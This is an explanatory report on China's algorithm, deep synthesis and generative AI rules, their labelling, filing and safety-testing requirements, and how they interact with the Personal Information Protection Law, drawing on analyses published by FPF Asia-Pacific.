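# Josh Lee Kok Thong and FPF Asia-Pacific on China's algorithm and generative AI rules

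## Whose analysis is it, and what did China's first two AI rules require?

China regulates artificial intelligence through binding rules for particular technologies. The Recommendation Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, cover algorithms that select, rank or push content online. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued all three jointly with other government bodies.

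The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that studies data protection and technology policy, has published analysis of these rules through its Asia-Pacific office (FPF APAC). Josh Lee Kok Thong leads the office, which promises neutrality between countries and between models of regulation, according to FPF's *The Asia-Pacific Team*. He previously managed Singapore's overall AI governance policies at the Personal Data Protection Commission, the national data protection regulator, according to his FPF staff profile, *Josh Lee Kok Thong*.

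### Who wrote what

Two of the three main FPF texts on China's AI rules are guest posts on the FPF blog by Yirong Sun, a research fellow at New York University School of Law, and Jingxian Zeng, a research fellow at the University of Hong Kong. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (June 2023) examines the draft of the Generative AI Measures, and *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (April 2024) compares that draft with the final text. Lee wrote none of the three texts, but he and his FPF colleague Sakshi Shivhare edited the second post; the first has no named editor. Both posts carry a notice that they reflect only their authors' opinion.

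The third text is *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024), a report that FPF published under its own name in May 2024. It surveys Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Dominic Paulger was FPF's policy manager for the region, and he thanks Lee as one of several reviewers.

The posts shown in Lee's staff profile are about a privacy symposium in Japan, a comparison of Singaporean and American AI frameworks, and cross-border data transfers. The opinions on China's AI rules in the three texts therefore belong to Sun and Zeng or to Paulger, not to Lee, whose role was editing and reviewing.

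### Where the rules sit in Chinese law

National laws rank highest in the Chinese system. The relevant ones here are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which has been in force since 1 November 2021. Administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below them and include the measures on internet information services that date from 2000. Departmental rules, which the CAC and the ministries issue, come next. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, describes China's AI regime as a series of departmental rules and other normative documents under the three national laws. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes technical standards that supply the detail. Paulger gives the example of a February 2024 standard on how to comply with the Generative AI Measures.

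Sun and Zeng call the Generative AI Measures a "binding administrative regulation", which can be misleading because in Chinese usage that term refers to rules at the State Council's level. The Measures are a departmental rule, which gives way to the levels above it. Under Article 2 of both the Recommendation Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions, laws and administrative regulations apply wherever they provide otherwise.

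The level also affects how much a regulator can fine. The CAC published the draft Recommendation Provisions in August 2021. In *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (Toner, 2021), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University pointed out that the draft capped ordinary fines at 30,000 yuan, then about $4,600. That had been the limit since 1996 for business-related breaches of ministries' own rules. Creemers expected the figure to rise after a recent revision of the law on administrative punishment, and the final text raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan, still a very small sum for a platform with billions in turnover.

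The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates China's AI regulation but shares formal authority with other agencies. The order that introduced the first rule, the CAC's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), also carries the names of the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. Paulger, however, describes China's approach as centralised, with the CAC responsible for every binding regulation.

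### The Recommendation Provisions

FPF's texts give the Recommendation Provisions very little space, although the rule's list of covered technologies begins with generative algorithms. Sun and Zeng's first post uses the rule mainly to compare scope: it applies regardless of who receives the service, while the generative AI rules concern services to "the public". Their second post repeats the comparison and cites the rule as the source of algorithm filing, the registration procedure described below. Paulger's appendix has entries for five Chinese documents but none for the Recommendation Provisions. He too cites the rule as the source of the filing procedure.

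The final text is available in English from Stanford's DigiChina project, where Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, also list the changes from the draft. Article 2 names five types of algorithm:

- those that generate or synthesise content
- those that personalise recommendations
- those that rank and select
- those that filter search results
- those that dispatch work or make decisions

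The rule thus covers search engines, online shops, ride-hailing and food delivery as well as video app feeds. It applies to companies that use such algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China. Inside Privacy (2022), a blog of the law firm Covington, noted that the rule does not expressly mention companies that build an algorithm and license it to someone else.

Many of the duties concern content. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and present suitable information on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. They may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, manipulate search rankings, or fake likes and comments. The draft had prohibited discriminatory or biased user tags, which are labels a platform attaches to people to choose content for them, but the final text dropped this ban.

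Under Article 17, which contains the best-known user right, a provider must offer either an option that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If the user switches it off, the provider must stop at once. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags used for personalised recommendations, and the provider must give them an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary in translation from CSIS, welcomed the off switch as a global precedent.

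Toner was more doubtful when she read the draft. Explicit tags are a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, picks its next video. Viewing time, clicks and followed accounts matter at least as much, and she saw no concise way to show users all this. Their realistic choice would be to turn personalisation off, and she thought few would give up what makes such an app enjoyable. Her objection still applies to the final text, which kept both the tag controls and the option to turn personalisation off.

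Article 21 forbids providers from using consumers' preferences, trading habits or similar characteristics to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms, but it does not define "unreasonable". Paul Triolo, another contributor to the 2021 collection, described the practice behind this rule, in which platforms charged more to returning customers, owners of expensive phones and people whose purchase history suggested a large budget.

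Article 18 requires providers to offer minors modes and services suited to their age. Providers may not push content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop harmful habits, and may not use recommendations to lead them into online addiction. 解 and colleagues summarise this as a duty to offer a minors' mode that limits both the types of content and the time of use. Article 18 itself does not specify a number of hours.

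Article 20 protects workers whose jobs are scheduled by algorithms. Platforms must safeguard their pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and decide rewards and penalties. Creemers linked the draft version to Chinese media coverage of food delivery drivers. The CAC returned to the issue in January 2026, when it issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce and travel platforms. In May it promised stronger regulation of discriminatory order allocation, unfair pricing and excessive delivery penalties, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

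The penalty articles help explain why further measures were necessary. Article 31 sets the fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of the switch-off right, the transparency duty and the filing duty, among others. The fine applies only if no higher law sets a penalty and either the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The articles on minors, workers and prices, three of the rule's most discussed protections, have no fine of their own. Under Article 32, regulators handle breaches of those articles under other relevant laws and rules.

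### Algorithm filing and security assessment

Both procedures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which can be called public-opinion services for short. Neither of China's first two AI rules defines the phrase. Under the Recommendation Provisions, algorithm filing works as follows:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider files through an online system. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to make public.
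2. The national or provincial internet regulator has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses and gives its reasons.
3. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.
4. The provider reports any change within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

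On paper, this is registration after launch. The regulator checks whether the file is complete, and Article 25 gives it no express power to reject an algorithm on its merits. The public sees less than the regulator, since the list of materials separates the self-assessment report from the information meant for publication. The CAC also releases lists, including one in June 2023 that named 41 providers of deep synthesis services, with entries such as Meituan's customer service algorithm and Baidu's PLATO model, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023). Some providers don't file, and missing algorithm and model filings were among six targets in the first phase of a three-month CAC campaign that began in May 2025, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025) reported.

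The security assessment is a separate duty, though Sun and Zeng observe that a filing usually accompanies one. Article 27 of the Recommendation Provisions requires public-opinion services to carry out an assessment under "relevant State regulations". Sun and Zeng name the regulation, one specifically on security assessments of public-opinion services. The authorities can also conduct assessments and inspections themselves and set deadlines for corrections. Providers must then supply technical support and data.

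The Deep Synthesis Provisions add two more precise triggers for an assessment. A provider must complete one when it launches a new product, application or function that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Anyone who supplies tools for generating or editing faces, voices and other biometric information must also assess those tools, either alone or through a professional body. This second duty also covers tools that generate objects or scenes that may bear on national security, the nation's image or the public interest. It depends on what the tool does, so it can apply to a company with a small audience. Neither rule requires anyone to publish the results.

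### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

FPF's coverage is much fuller here. Paulger sets out the duties by actor, and readers can check his account against the final text in AGORA's copy of China Law Translate's English translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Deep synthesis technology includes chatbots, automatic writing, voice cloning, music generation, face swapping, image generation and restoration, and digital characters.

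Most obligations fall on service providers, the organisations and individuals that offer deep synthesis to users. They must have systems for user registration, ethics review, data security, fraud prevention and emergency response. They must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by technical or manual means, and keep logs. When they find illegal content, they must act on and report it. When users spread false information, they must also publish a correction.

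Providers must also verify users' identities through mobile numbers, identity card numbers, business registration codes or the state's online identity service. Paulger describes this as a ban on access for people who do not give a genuine identity. Article 9 is somewhat narrower, since it only forbids providers to offer "information publication services" to unverified users.

Technical supporters are companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. This category closes the gap that Inside Privacy noticed in the earlier rule. Paulger lists three duties for them: managing training data securely, seeing to consent for the editing of faces and voices, and carrying out security assessments of sensitive tools. His table leaves out a fourth duty, algorithm filing, which Article 19 extends to technical supporters. 解 and colleagues read Article 19 as covering those whose technology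 can influence public opinion.

Users have fewer obligations, and Paulger's table has no separate row for them, but the general prohibitions apply to them directly. Nobody may use deep synthesis to make or spread illegal information, or to harm national security, the nation's image, the public interest or other people's rights. Neither providers nor users may produce or spread fake news.

App stores must review a deep synthesis app before listing it and confirm that its security assessment and filing are in order. If the app breaks the rules, they must respond with measures such as a warning, suspension or removal.

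The labelling system uses two kinds of label. Article 16 requires providers to attach a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, without interfering with use. Paulger calls this watermarking. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where content could confuse or mislead the public. It covers text from services that simulate a human writer or speaker, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or altered faces, realistic immersive scenes, and other services that significantly alter content. For anything else, the provider must offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 prohibits any organisation or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of label.

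The rule sets no fines of its own. Article 22 refers to other laws and calls for heavier penalties when the consequences are serious. If regulators find a larger security risk, they can also require a service to suspend updates or new registrations.

Accounts of this rule give different dates because Chinese rules go through several formal steps. Paulger writes that China "enacted" it on 3 November 2022, when a meeting of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the text. AGORA gives 25 November, the date on the joint order promulgating it (CAC, *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services*, 2022). The CAC posted the rule online on 11 December, according to a translated copy of its web page (CAC, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services*, 2022). The rule's duties first applied on 10 January 2023.

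| Step | Recommendation Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft open for comment | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Adoption by the CAC | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
| Promulgation by joint order | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| Online publication | 4 January 2022 | 11 December 2022 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |

### Labelling since 2025

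China now has a separate rule on labelling AI-generated content, issued after all three FPF texts. The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued it jointly, and it took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. It distinguishes explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit labels in a file's metadata. Starling Lab (2026) describes both as mandatory for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) refers more loosely to "visible or embedded identifiers".

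The core labelling requirements have not changed since then, according to BowerGroupAsia's *AI-Generated Content Labeling*, and the CAC has turned to enforcement. In February 2026 it concluded investigations into several platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). In April it announced penalties against three platforms and consequences for the individuals responsible. By September a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, Xinhua reported. Those totals also include false information, impersonation, and violent or vulgar material, so they are a poor measure of how many services label their output correctly.

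New and draft rules extend labelling to particular products. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a serial in very short instalments, must carry a prominent notice, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). In April the CAC published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", which Mondaq (2026) describes as extending the deep synthesis and labelling rules to avatars, including those in advertising.

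In July 2026 the CAC proposed a larger change, a rewrite of the measures on internet information services that would expand them from 27 articles to 94, as MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reported. A new section on "intelligent information services" would require labels on AI-generated content, bar providers from forcing such services on users, and protect platform workers, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The draft would also repeat the security assessment duty for public-opinion services. Comments closed on 2 August. The measures are an administrative regulation, as CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) notes. Adoption would therefore raise duties now set by departmental rules to the State Council's level, where the limits on ministry fines do not apply.

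## What do the 2023 generative AI measures require, and how did they change from the draft?

The Generative AI Measures extend the filing and labelling duties of the two earlier rules to chatbots, image generators and similar services, and add detailed duties on training data. The Deep Synthesis Provisions covered training data only in general terms. In *A Red Flag?*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Abiri and Huang (2023) see this gap as the reason a separate rule followed so soon.

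The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved a revised text on 23 May, and seven agencies issued it jointly on 10 July. Sun and Zeng think several changes came from comments by legal experts, research institutes and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives the draft in English, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the issued version.

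### Who has to comply

The draft covered generative AI services for "the public" in mainland China but did not define the term. In their first post, Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft covered a model licensed to one company for in-house use, a service open only to certain institutions, or an open-source model that anyone can download. They also warned that a common translation of Article 2 makes it seem that development alone triggers the rule. The Chinese text supports their warning, since it ties development and use to offering a service to the public.

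Article 2 of the final Measures exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures therefore do not cover a bank that runs a chatbot only for its own staff. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a large carve-out that covers applications intended for enterprises and universities.

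Abiri and Huang interpret "the public" differently. In Chinese criminal and administrative law, the term can include companies, and the test is whether the users are an indeterminate group. On that view, a business tool that any firm can sign up for is a public service. The wording of the measures allows their reading, because the exemption is for organisations that do not serve the public and does not mention business customers.

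A business can count as a provider even if it did not train the model itself. Both versions cover services offered through a programming interface, and Sun and Zeng pointed out in their first post that small businesses building on open-source models would face the same duties as large developers. Many of these models come without full details of their training data, and several contributors may have modified them in turn. A business using such a model may be unable to describe the data or retrain the model. Sun and Zeng expected these businesses to use contracts to pass the risk back to developers.

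The measures cover foreign services if the mainland public can use them. Sun and Zeng's second post presents this as a change, although they had already found it in the draft in their first post. Article 20 is new. It has the CAC notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which Sun and Zeng expect to mean blocking.

The authorities were already restricting access to chatbots before the Measures took effect. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, Zhang notes.

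### Training data and annotation

Article 7 of the draft required chatbot providers to use training data that came from lawful sources and did not infringe intellectual property, and to "be able to ensure" that the data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Chinese companies and lawyers objected that nobody could guarantee this for text from the open internet or for synthetic data. The final text instead requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve the data on those four points. It keeps the duties on lawful sources and intellectual property, and adds that any foundation model a provider builds on must also have a lawful source.

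The standard for the chatbot's answers changed in the same way. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Article 4 of the final text requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

The duties on annotation, in which people label examples for the model to learn from, became slightly heavier. Both versions require clear labelling rules, training for the annotators and spot checks. The final text also requires an assessment of labelling quality and says the training must raise annotators' awareness of the law.

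### Before launch

The draft required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithms before serving the public. Seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring the assessment only of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise society, according to Sun and Zeng's first post. Article 17 of the final text limits both the assessment and the filing to such services.

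Sun and Zeng's second post describes the assessment and filing as requirements that offset lighter penalties. However, Article 17 is itself looser than the draft, because it applies these requirements only to public-opinion services, while the CAC's draft applied them to all services.

Article 17 also no longer states that the procedures must come before launch. Zhang nevertheless describes the assessment as a licence that no other country required. Early practice fits her description. By 4 September 2023, less than a month after the Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed algorithm filing and "received approval" to offer their services to the public. Sun and Zeng infer that the eleven had also passed security assessments. They could not tell whether all eleven had to file, and suggest that some may have filed voluntarily to reduce later risk.

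### Running the service

The final text requires a provider to sign a service agreement with each registered user, which the draft did not. Sun and Zeng read this as some openness to letting providers and users divide risk. But a provider cannot pass all of its liability to users, because Article 9 also makes it responsible as a "producer of online information content".

That phrase comes from CAC rules of 2019, which use it for people and organisations that create or publish content online. The draft used a new, undefined term. Sun and Zeng find the final wording clearer but still an awkward fit, because the user's prompt leads a chatbot to produce a given text. They expect the exact scope to become clear only when the CAC investigates a case.

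The final text imposes duties on users. Article 4 covers the "provision and use" of services, while the draft covered only their provision. The draft required providers to suspend or terminate service for users who broke the law or violated business ethics or social morality, for example by posting spam. Article 14 now covers only illegal activity and lets providers start by warning the user or limiting functions. Providers must also keep records and report the user to the authorities.

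The draft mainly covered complaints from users. Article 15 of the final measures opens the procedure to the general public. It requires providers to offer an easy-to-use portal, set and publish their own time limits, and reply with the outcome.

Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng say that this explicitly requires providers to hand over their training data and algorithms, whereas the draft asked only for descriptions. Their reading goes further than the text, which requires explanations and support but does not mention handing over a full dataset or model. Inspectors could still argue that this is necessary in a particular case. Article 19 obliges them to keep trade secrets and personal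 information confidential.

### Illegal content and retraining

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, stop its transmission, remove it, report it and take corrective measures "such as model optimization training". Sun and Zeng write in their second post that the provider need only take the first four steps. Paulger includes retraining in his list of duties.

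The draft had given providers three months to prevent the same content from appearing again, through retraining or similar methods. The final text keeps retraining but drops the deadline and the express goal of preventing a repeat. Zhang thinks dropping the deadline could be a large relief because foundation models are expensive to train. The final text also narrows the duty from any content that broke the Measures to illegal content.

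### Are the penalties lighter?

The final text removed fines and termination of service only from the fallback penalties, though Sun and Zeng say that it relaxed the penalties by removing all references to them. Both the draft and the final text first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and other laws and administrative regulations. The penalties in the rule itself apply only where those laws and regulations provide none.

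In the draft, the fallback penalty for serious cases, or for providers that refused to make corrections, was suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 21 of the final Measures keeps the earlier steps of warnings, public criticism and orders to correct, but then provides only for suspension. A provider that breaks a duty found only in the Measures therefore no longer risks a fine. A provider that also breaks one of the national laws is no better off than under the draft. Those laws can also become stricter without any change to the Measures. For example, China has since amended the Cybersecurity Law to raise maximum fines, with effect from 1 January 2026.

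### Conduct or outcomes?

According to Sun and Zeng, the final text moved from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. Zhang similarly describes a shift towards a negligence standard, under which a provider is liable if it failed to take proper care. These two accounts are not fully independent, since Zhang thanks Zeng for research assistance.

Abiri and Huang read the same text as imposing "outcome-based liability". They argue that Chinese courts and regulators usually judge whether measures were "effective" by their results. Their example is the noise pollution law, which requires anyone who emits noise to take effective measures to reduce it. They add that the Measures do not exempt a provider that took sufficient care, and that a provider is answerable for defamation or false data in a chatbot's reply because it is responsible as a content producer.

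Sun and Zeng have the better case on the quality of training data and the accuracy of answers. Even if regulators judge "effective" by results, the final measures require improvement, whereas the draft required truth. Abiri and Huang are closer to the text on prohibited content. Article 4 bans such content outright, Article 9 makes the provider responsible as its producer, and neither article includes a defence of reasonable care.

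Abiri and Huang also disagree with Zhang about the purpose of the measures. They believe Chinese regulators probably want to slow generative AI down for political reasons, while Zhang sees the measures as a signal to investors, officials and courts that the state favours growth. The changes from the draft support Zhang's view more. Three articles in the final version promote innovation, computing infrastructure and shared training data, and Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision.

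### Did the CAC lose ground?

Sun and Zeng conclude that the CAC plays a less prominent role in the final text, while Paulger describes a centralised system led by the CAC. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the final order, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also carries the names of the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. There had been joint orders before, but this one included agencies whose main task is to promote technology and industry. Zhang believes the planning, science and industry bodies counterbalance the CAC's wish for strict rules.

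Several articles changed accordingly. The draft left further requirements on training data to the CAC, while the final text leaves them to the "relevant departments in charge". Article 16 requires each department to supervise generative AI within its own field.

Paulger's description still holds for day-to-day regulation. The CAC led the drafting, approved the text at its own meeting before the joint order, and runs the filing system. It also starts any action against foreign services under Article 20. So it had to share control over the rule's content but kept most of the work of applying it.

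### The content tests

The Measures do not specify how many bad answers a chatbot may give. TC260 supplied figures on 29 February 2024, in a technical document that providers use for the safety assessment they submit when filing. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. It lists 31 types of risk in five areas:

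- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, such as inciting separatism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information

A provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check again after collection, and then filter the data it keeps.

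For the later tests, the provider builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The keywords need to cover only the first two areas, while the questions must cover all 31 risks. Both totals are recommendations, which Paulger does not mention when reporting them. The document uses "should" for both, and missing them does not affect the overall result, but the pass marks below are requirements.

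| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | at least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
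| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive subject. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes.

The 90% mark is also relevant to the dispute about outcomes, because a chatbot can pass even if up to a tenth of its sampled answers have problems. But passing does not protect the provider from liability for a particular answer.

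A national standard, GB/T 45654—2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has succeeded the TC260 document in practice. The standard is based on the 2024 text, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), but its preface does not state that it formally replaces that text. The 31 risks, the 5% rule and the 90% mark for answers remain, while the figures for keywords and test questions are now in an appendix of reference methods.

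Some requirements are new, including regular checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for models that run on a user's own device. Others became looser. Under the 2024 document, providers had to act, for example by suspending service, when a user entered illegal or harmful text three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set and announce their own limits. The chapter on model safety also omits an earlier requirement that providers building on another company's foundation model use one already filed with the regulator. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

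### Later rules

Sun and Zeng expected a general AI law to follow. The State Council had announced plans for one in 2023, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had drafted a model law with a national AI office and a "negative list". According to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026), China still had no single comprehensive AI law by late January 2026, and the Measures remained among its main AI rules.

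China has instead continued to add rules for particular services. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, which would require providers to respond to signs of emotional dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These rules cover adults as well as minors. The April 2023 draft of the Measures would also have required providers to prevent all users from relying too heavily on generated content or becoming addicted to it, but Article 10 of the final text protects only minors. The 2025 draft also builds on the Measures' security assessment by requiring one once a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

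## How does China's personal information law apply alongside the AI rules?

The AI rules require companies to have a lawful source for personal data, and the PIPL largely determines which sources are lawful. Article 7 of the Generative AI Measures, for example, requires consent for personal data in a training set unless laws or administrative regulations provide another legal basis. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, give the PIPL in English. Article 13 lists seven legal bases:

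- the person's consent
- necessity for a contract with the person, or for managing staff under lawful labour rules
- necessity for a legal duty
- public health incidents, and emergencies that threaten life, health or property
- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest, within a reasonable scope
- reasonable use of data that the person has made public or that is otherwise lawfully public
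- other circumstances set by laws and administrative regulations

China's personal information law does not include a company's "legitimate interests" as a general basis for processing personal information, so a commercial AI developer usually has to rely on consent or on public data. The CAC cannot add a basis through its AI rules, because they are departmental rules and the law allows additional bases only through laws and administrative regulations.

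Companies that the Generative AI Measures exempt, such as a bank whose chatbot is only for its own staff, still need a legal basis under the PIPL for any personal data they use.

### How each AI rule connects to the law

Article 24 of the PIPL took effect four months before the Recommendation Provisions and already contained two of their best-known protections, the option to avoid personalised recommendations and the ban on unreasonable price differences. The option also covers personalised advertising.

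Under the PIPL, when an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The Recommendation Provisions have no equivalent right of refusal, but as 解 and colleagues note, they require providers to explain the basic logic of recommendations to users generally. The PIPL also requires companies to conduct an impact assessment before using personal data for automated decisions and to keep the report for at least three years.

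The overlap matters most for penalties. The Recommendation Provisions set no fine for unfair pricing, but a platform that uses personal data to overcharge returning customers also breaks Article 24 of the PIPL and risks that law's much larger fines.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions overlap with the PIPL when a company handles face or voice data. Article 28 of the PIPL classes biometric data as "sensitive", so the company needs a specific purpose, a real need and strict protection. Article 29 requires separate consent, given specifically for that use. The company must also explain why it needs the data and how the use may affect the person.

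Paulger writes that companies that provide or support face and voice editing must notify people and obtain their consent. Article 14 of the rule instead tells those companies to prompt the user to notify the person being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. The PIPL exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family affairs, so a user who puts a friend's face into a private joke may have no duties under that law, but the exemption does not cover the company that processes the image.

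The Generative AI Measures cover both training data and the data that users supply. Under Article 11, providers must protect prompts and usage records. They may not collect unnecessary personal data, or unlawfully keep or share records that identify a user. They must also respond promptly when people ask to see, copy, correct, supplement or delete their data. Most of these duties repeat the PIPL, which gives people the same rights in Articles 45 to 47.

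### Public web pages

Paulger examines three ways a company might obtain personal data to train a generative model: crawling public web pages, collecting users' prompts and reusing existing records. A company building a customer service chatbot could use all three.

Consent is impractical for crawled pages. The company cannot identify everyone who appears in them and often has no way to contact those it can identify. It would therefore turn to the basis for public data in Article 13(6), which Article 27 limits in several ways:

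1. The person must have made the data public, or it must be lawfully public in some other way. Leaked records fail this test even if anyone can find them online.
2. The use must stay within a reasonable scope.
3. The person must not have clearly refused.
4. If the use has a significant impact on the person's rights and interests, the company must obtain consent after all.

Paulger adds that this basis does not cover sensitive data. He reads Article 29 as always requiring consent for such data. A large crawl will almost certainly contain some, such as posts about someone's illness or religion.

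Two national standards that took effect on the same day are less strict on this point. They are the general safety standard, GB/T 45654—2025, and GB/T 45652—2025, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (the training data standard). The training data standard requires a company collecting sensitive data to have separate consent "or" another circumstance provided by law. In CSET's translation, the general standard uses "and" in the matching requirement but "or" in the method for checking it. Even if another legal basis can replace consent, Article 28 still requires the company to have a specific purpose and a real need, which is difficult for an indiscriminate crawl.

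The two standards also differ in how they check compliance. Under the general standard, assessors sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data and accept either consent or another lawful basis for any personal data they find. The training data standard's requirements also allow either basis, but its test checks only for records of the person's authorisation. If the test is read literally, a company that lawfully relied on public data could meet the requirement and fail the test.

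Both standards prohibit collecting data that others have clearly marked as off limits. Under the general standard, this includes web pages that block crawlers and personal data whose owner has refused collection, which helps put the refusal right in Article 27 into practice. But the suggested check for such data covers only 100 items, so it would miss most isolated violations in a large crawl.

### Does a defamatory answer show that training had a significant impact?

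Paulger thinks the public-data basis may be hard to use because of the fourth condition. Models trained on public data have produced false and potentially defamatory statements, so a company may struggle to argue that training has no significant impact on the people in the data. He gives two examples from April 2023. ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against a law professor and gave as its source a *Washington Post* article that did not exist, as the newspaper itself reported. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been convicted of bribery and imprisoned.

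These cases show that a chatbot's answers can harm people, but they don't establish that using public data about those people caused the harm. The model could not have learned the accusation against the professor from an article that never existed. Removing his data might have made the false answer less likely, but a model can also invent claims about a name that a user types in. Article 27 is also about the effect on the individual. A crawl may include millions of people, and two known victims are weak evidence of the risk to each of the others.

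The general safety standard slightly supports separating the two harms, because its list of risks has one entry for defaming someone and another for infringing personal data rights. But the list classifies harmful content and does not interpret the PIPL.

Other parts of the PIPL support Paulger's view. Article 4 defines the handling of personal data to include collection, use, processing and disclosure, so a regulator could treat training and answering as stages of one activity. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before any use with a major influence on individuals, and Article 56 requires that assessment to cover security risks and effects on people's rights. A developer that knows models invent facts about named people would find it hard to leave that risk out of the assessment.

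Memorisation links training to harm more directly. A model can reproduce passages or images from its training data, either by accident or because someone wrote a prompt to extract them. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, has warned that leaks of this general kind are a common weakness in domestic models, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026). Paulger describes a Californian artist who found photographs from her private medical records in a dataset used to train several image models. Under the PIPL, a company could not have relied on the public-data basis for those photographs, because they were medical and had not been lawfully published.

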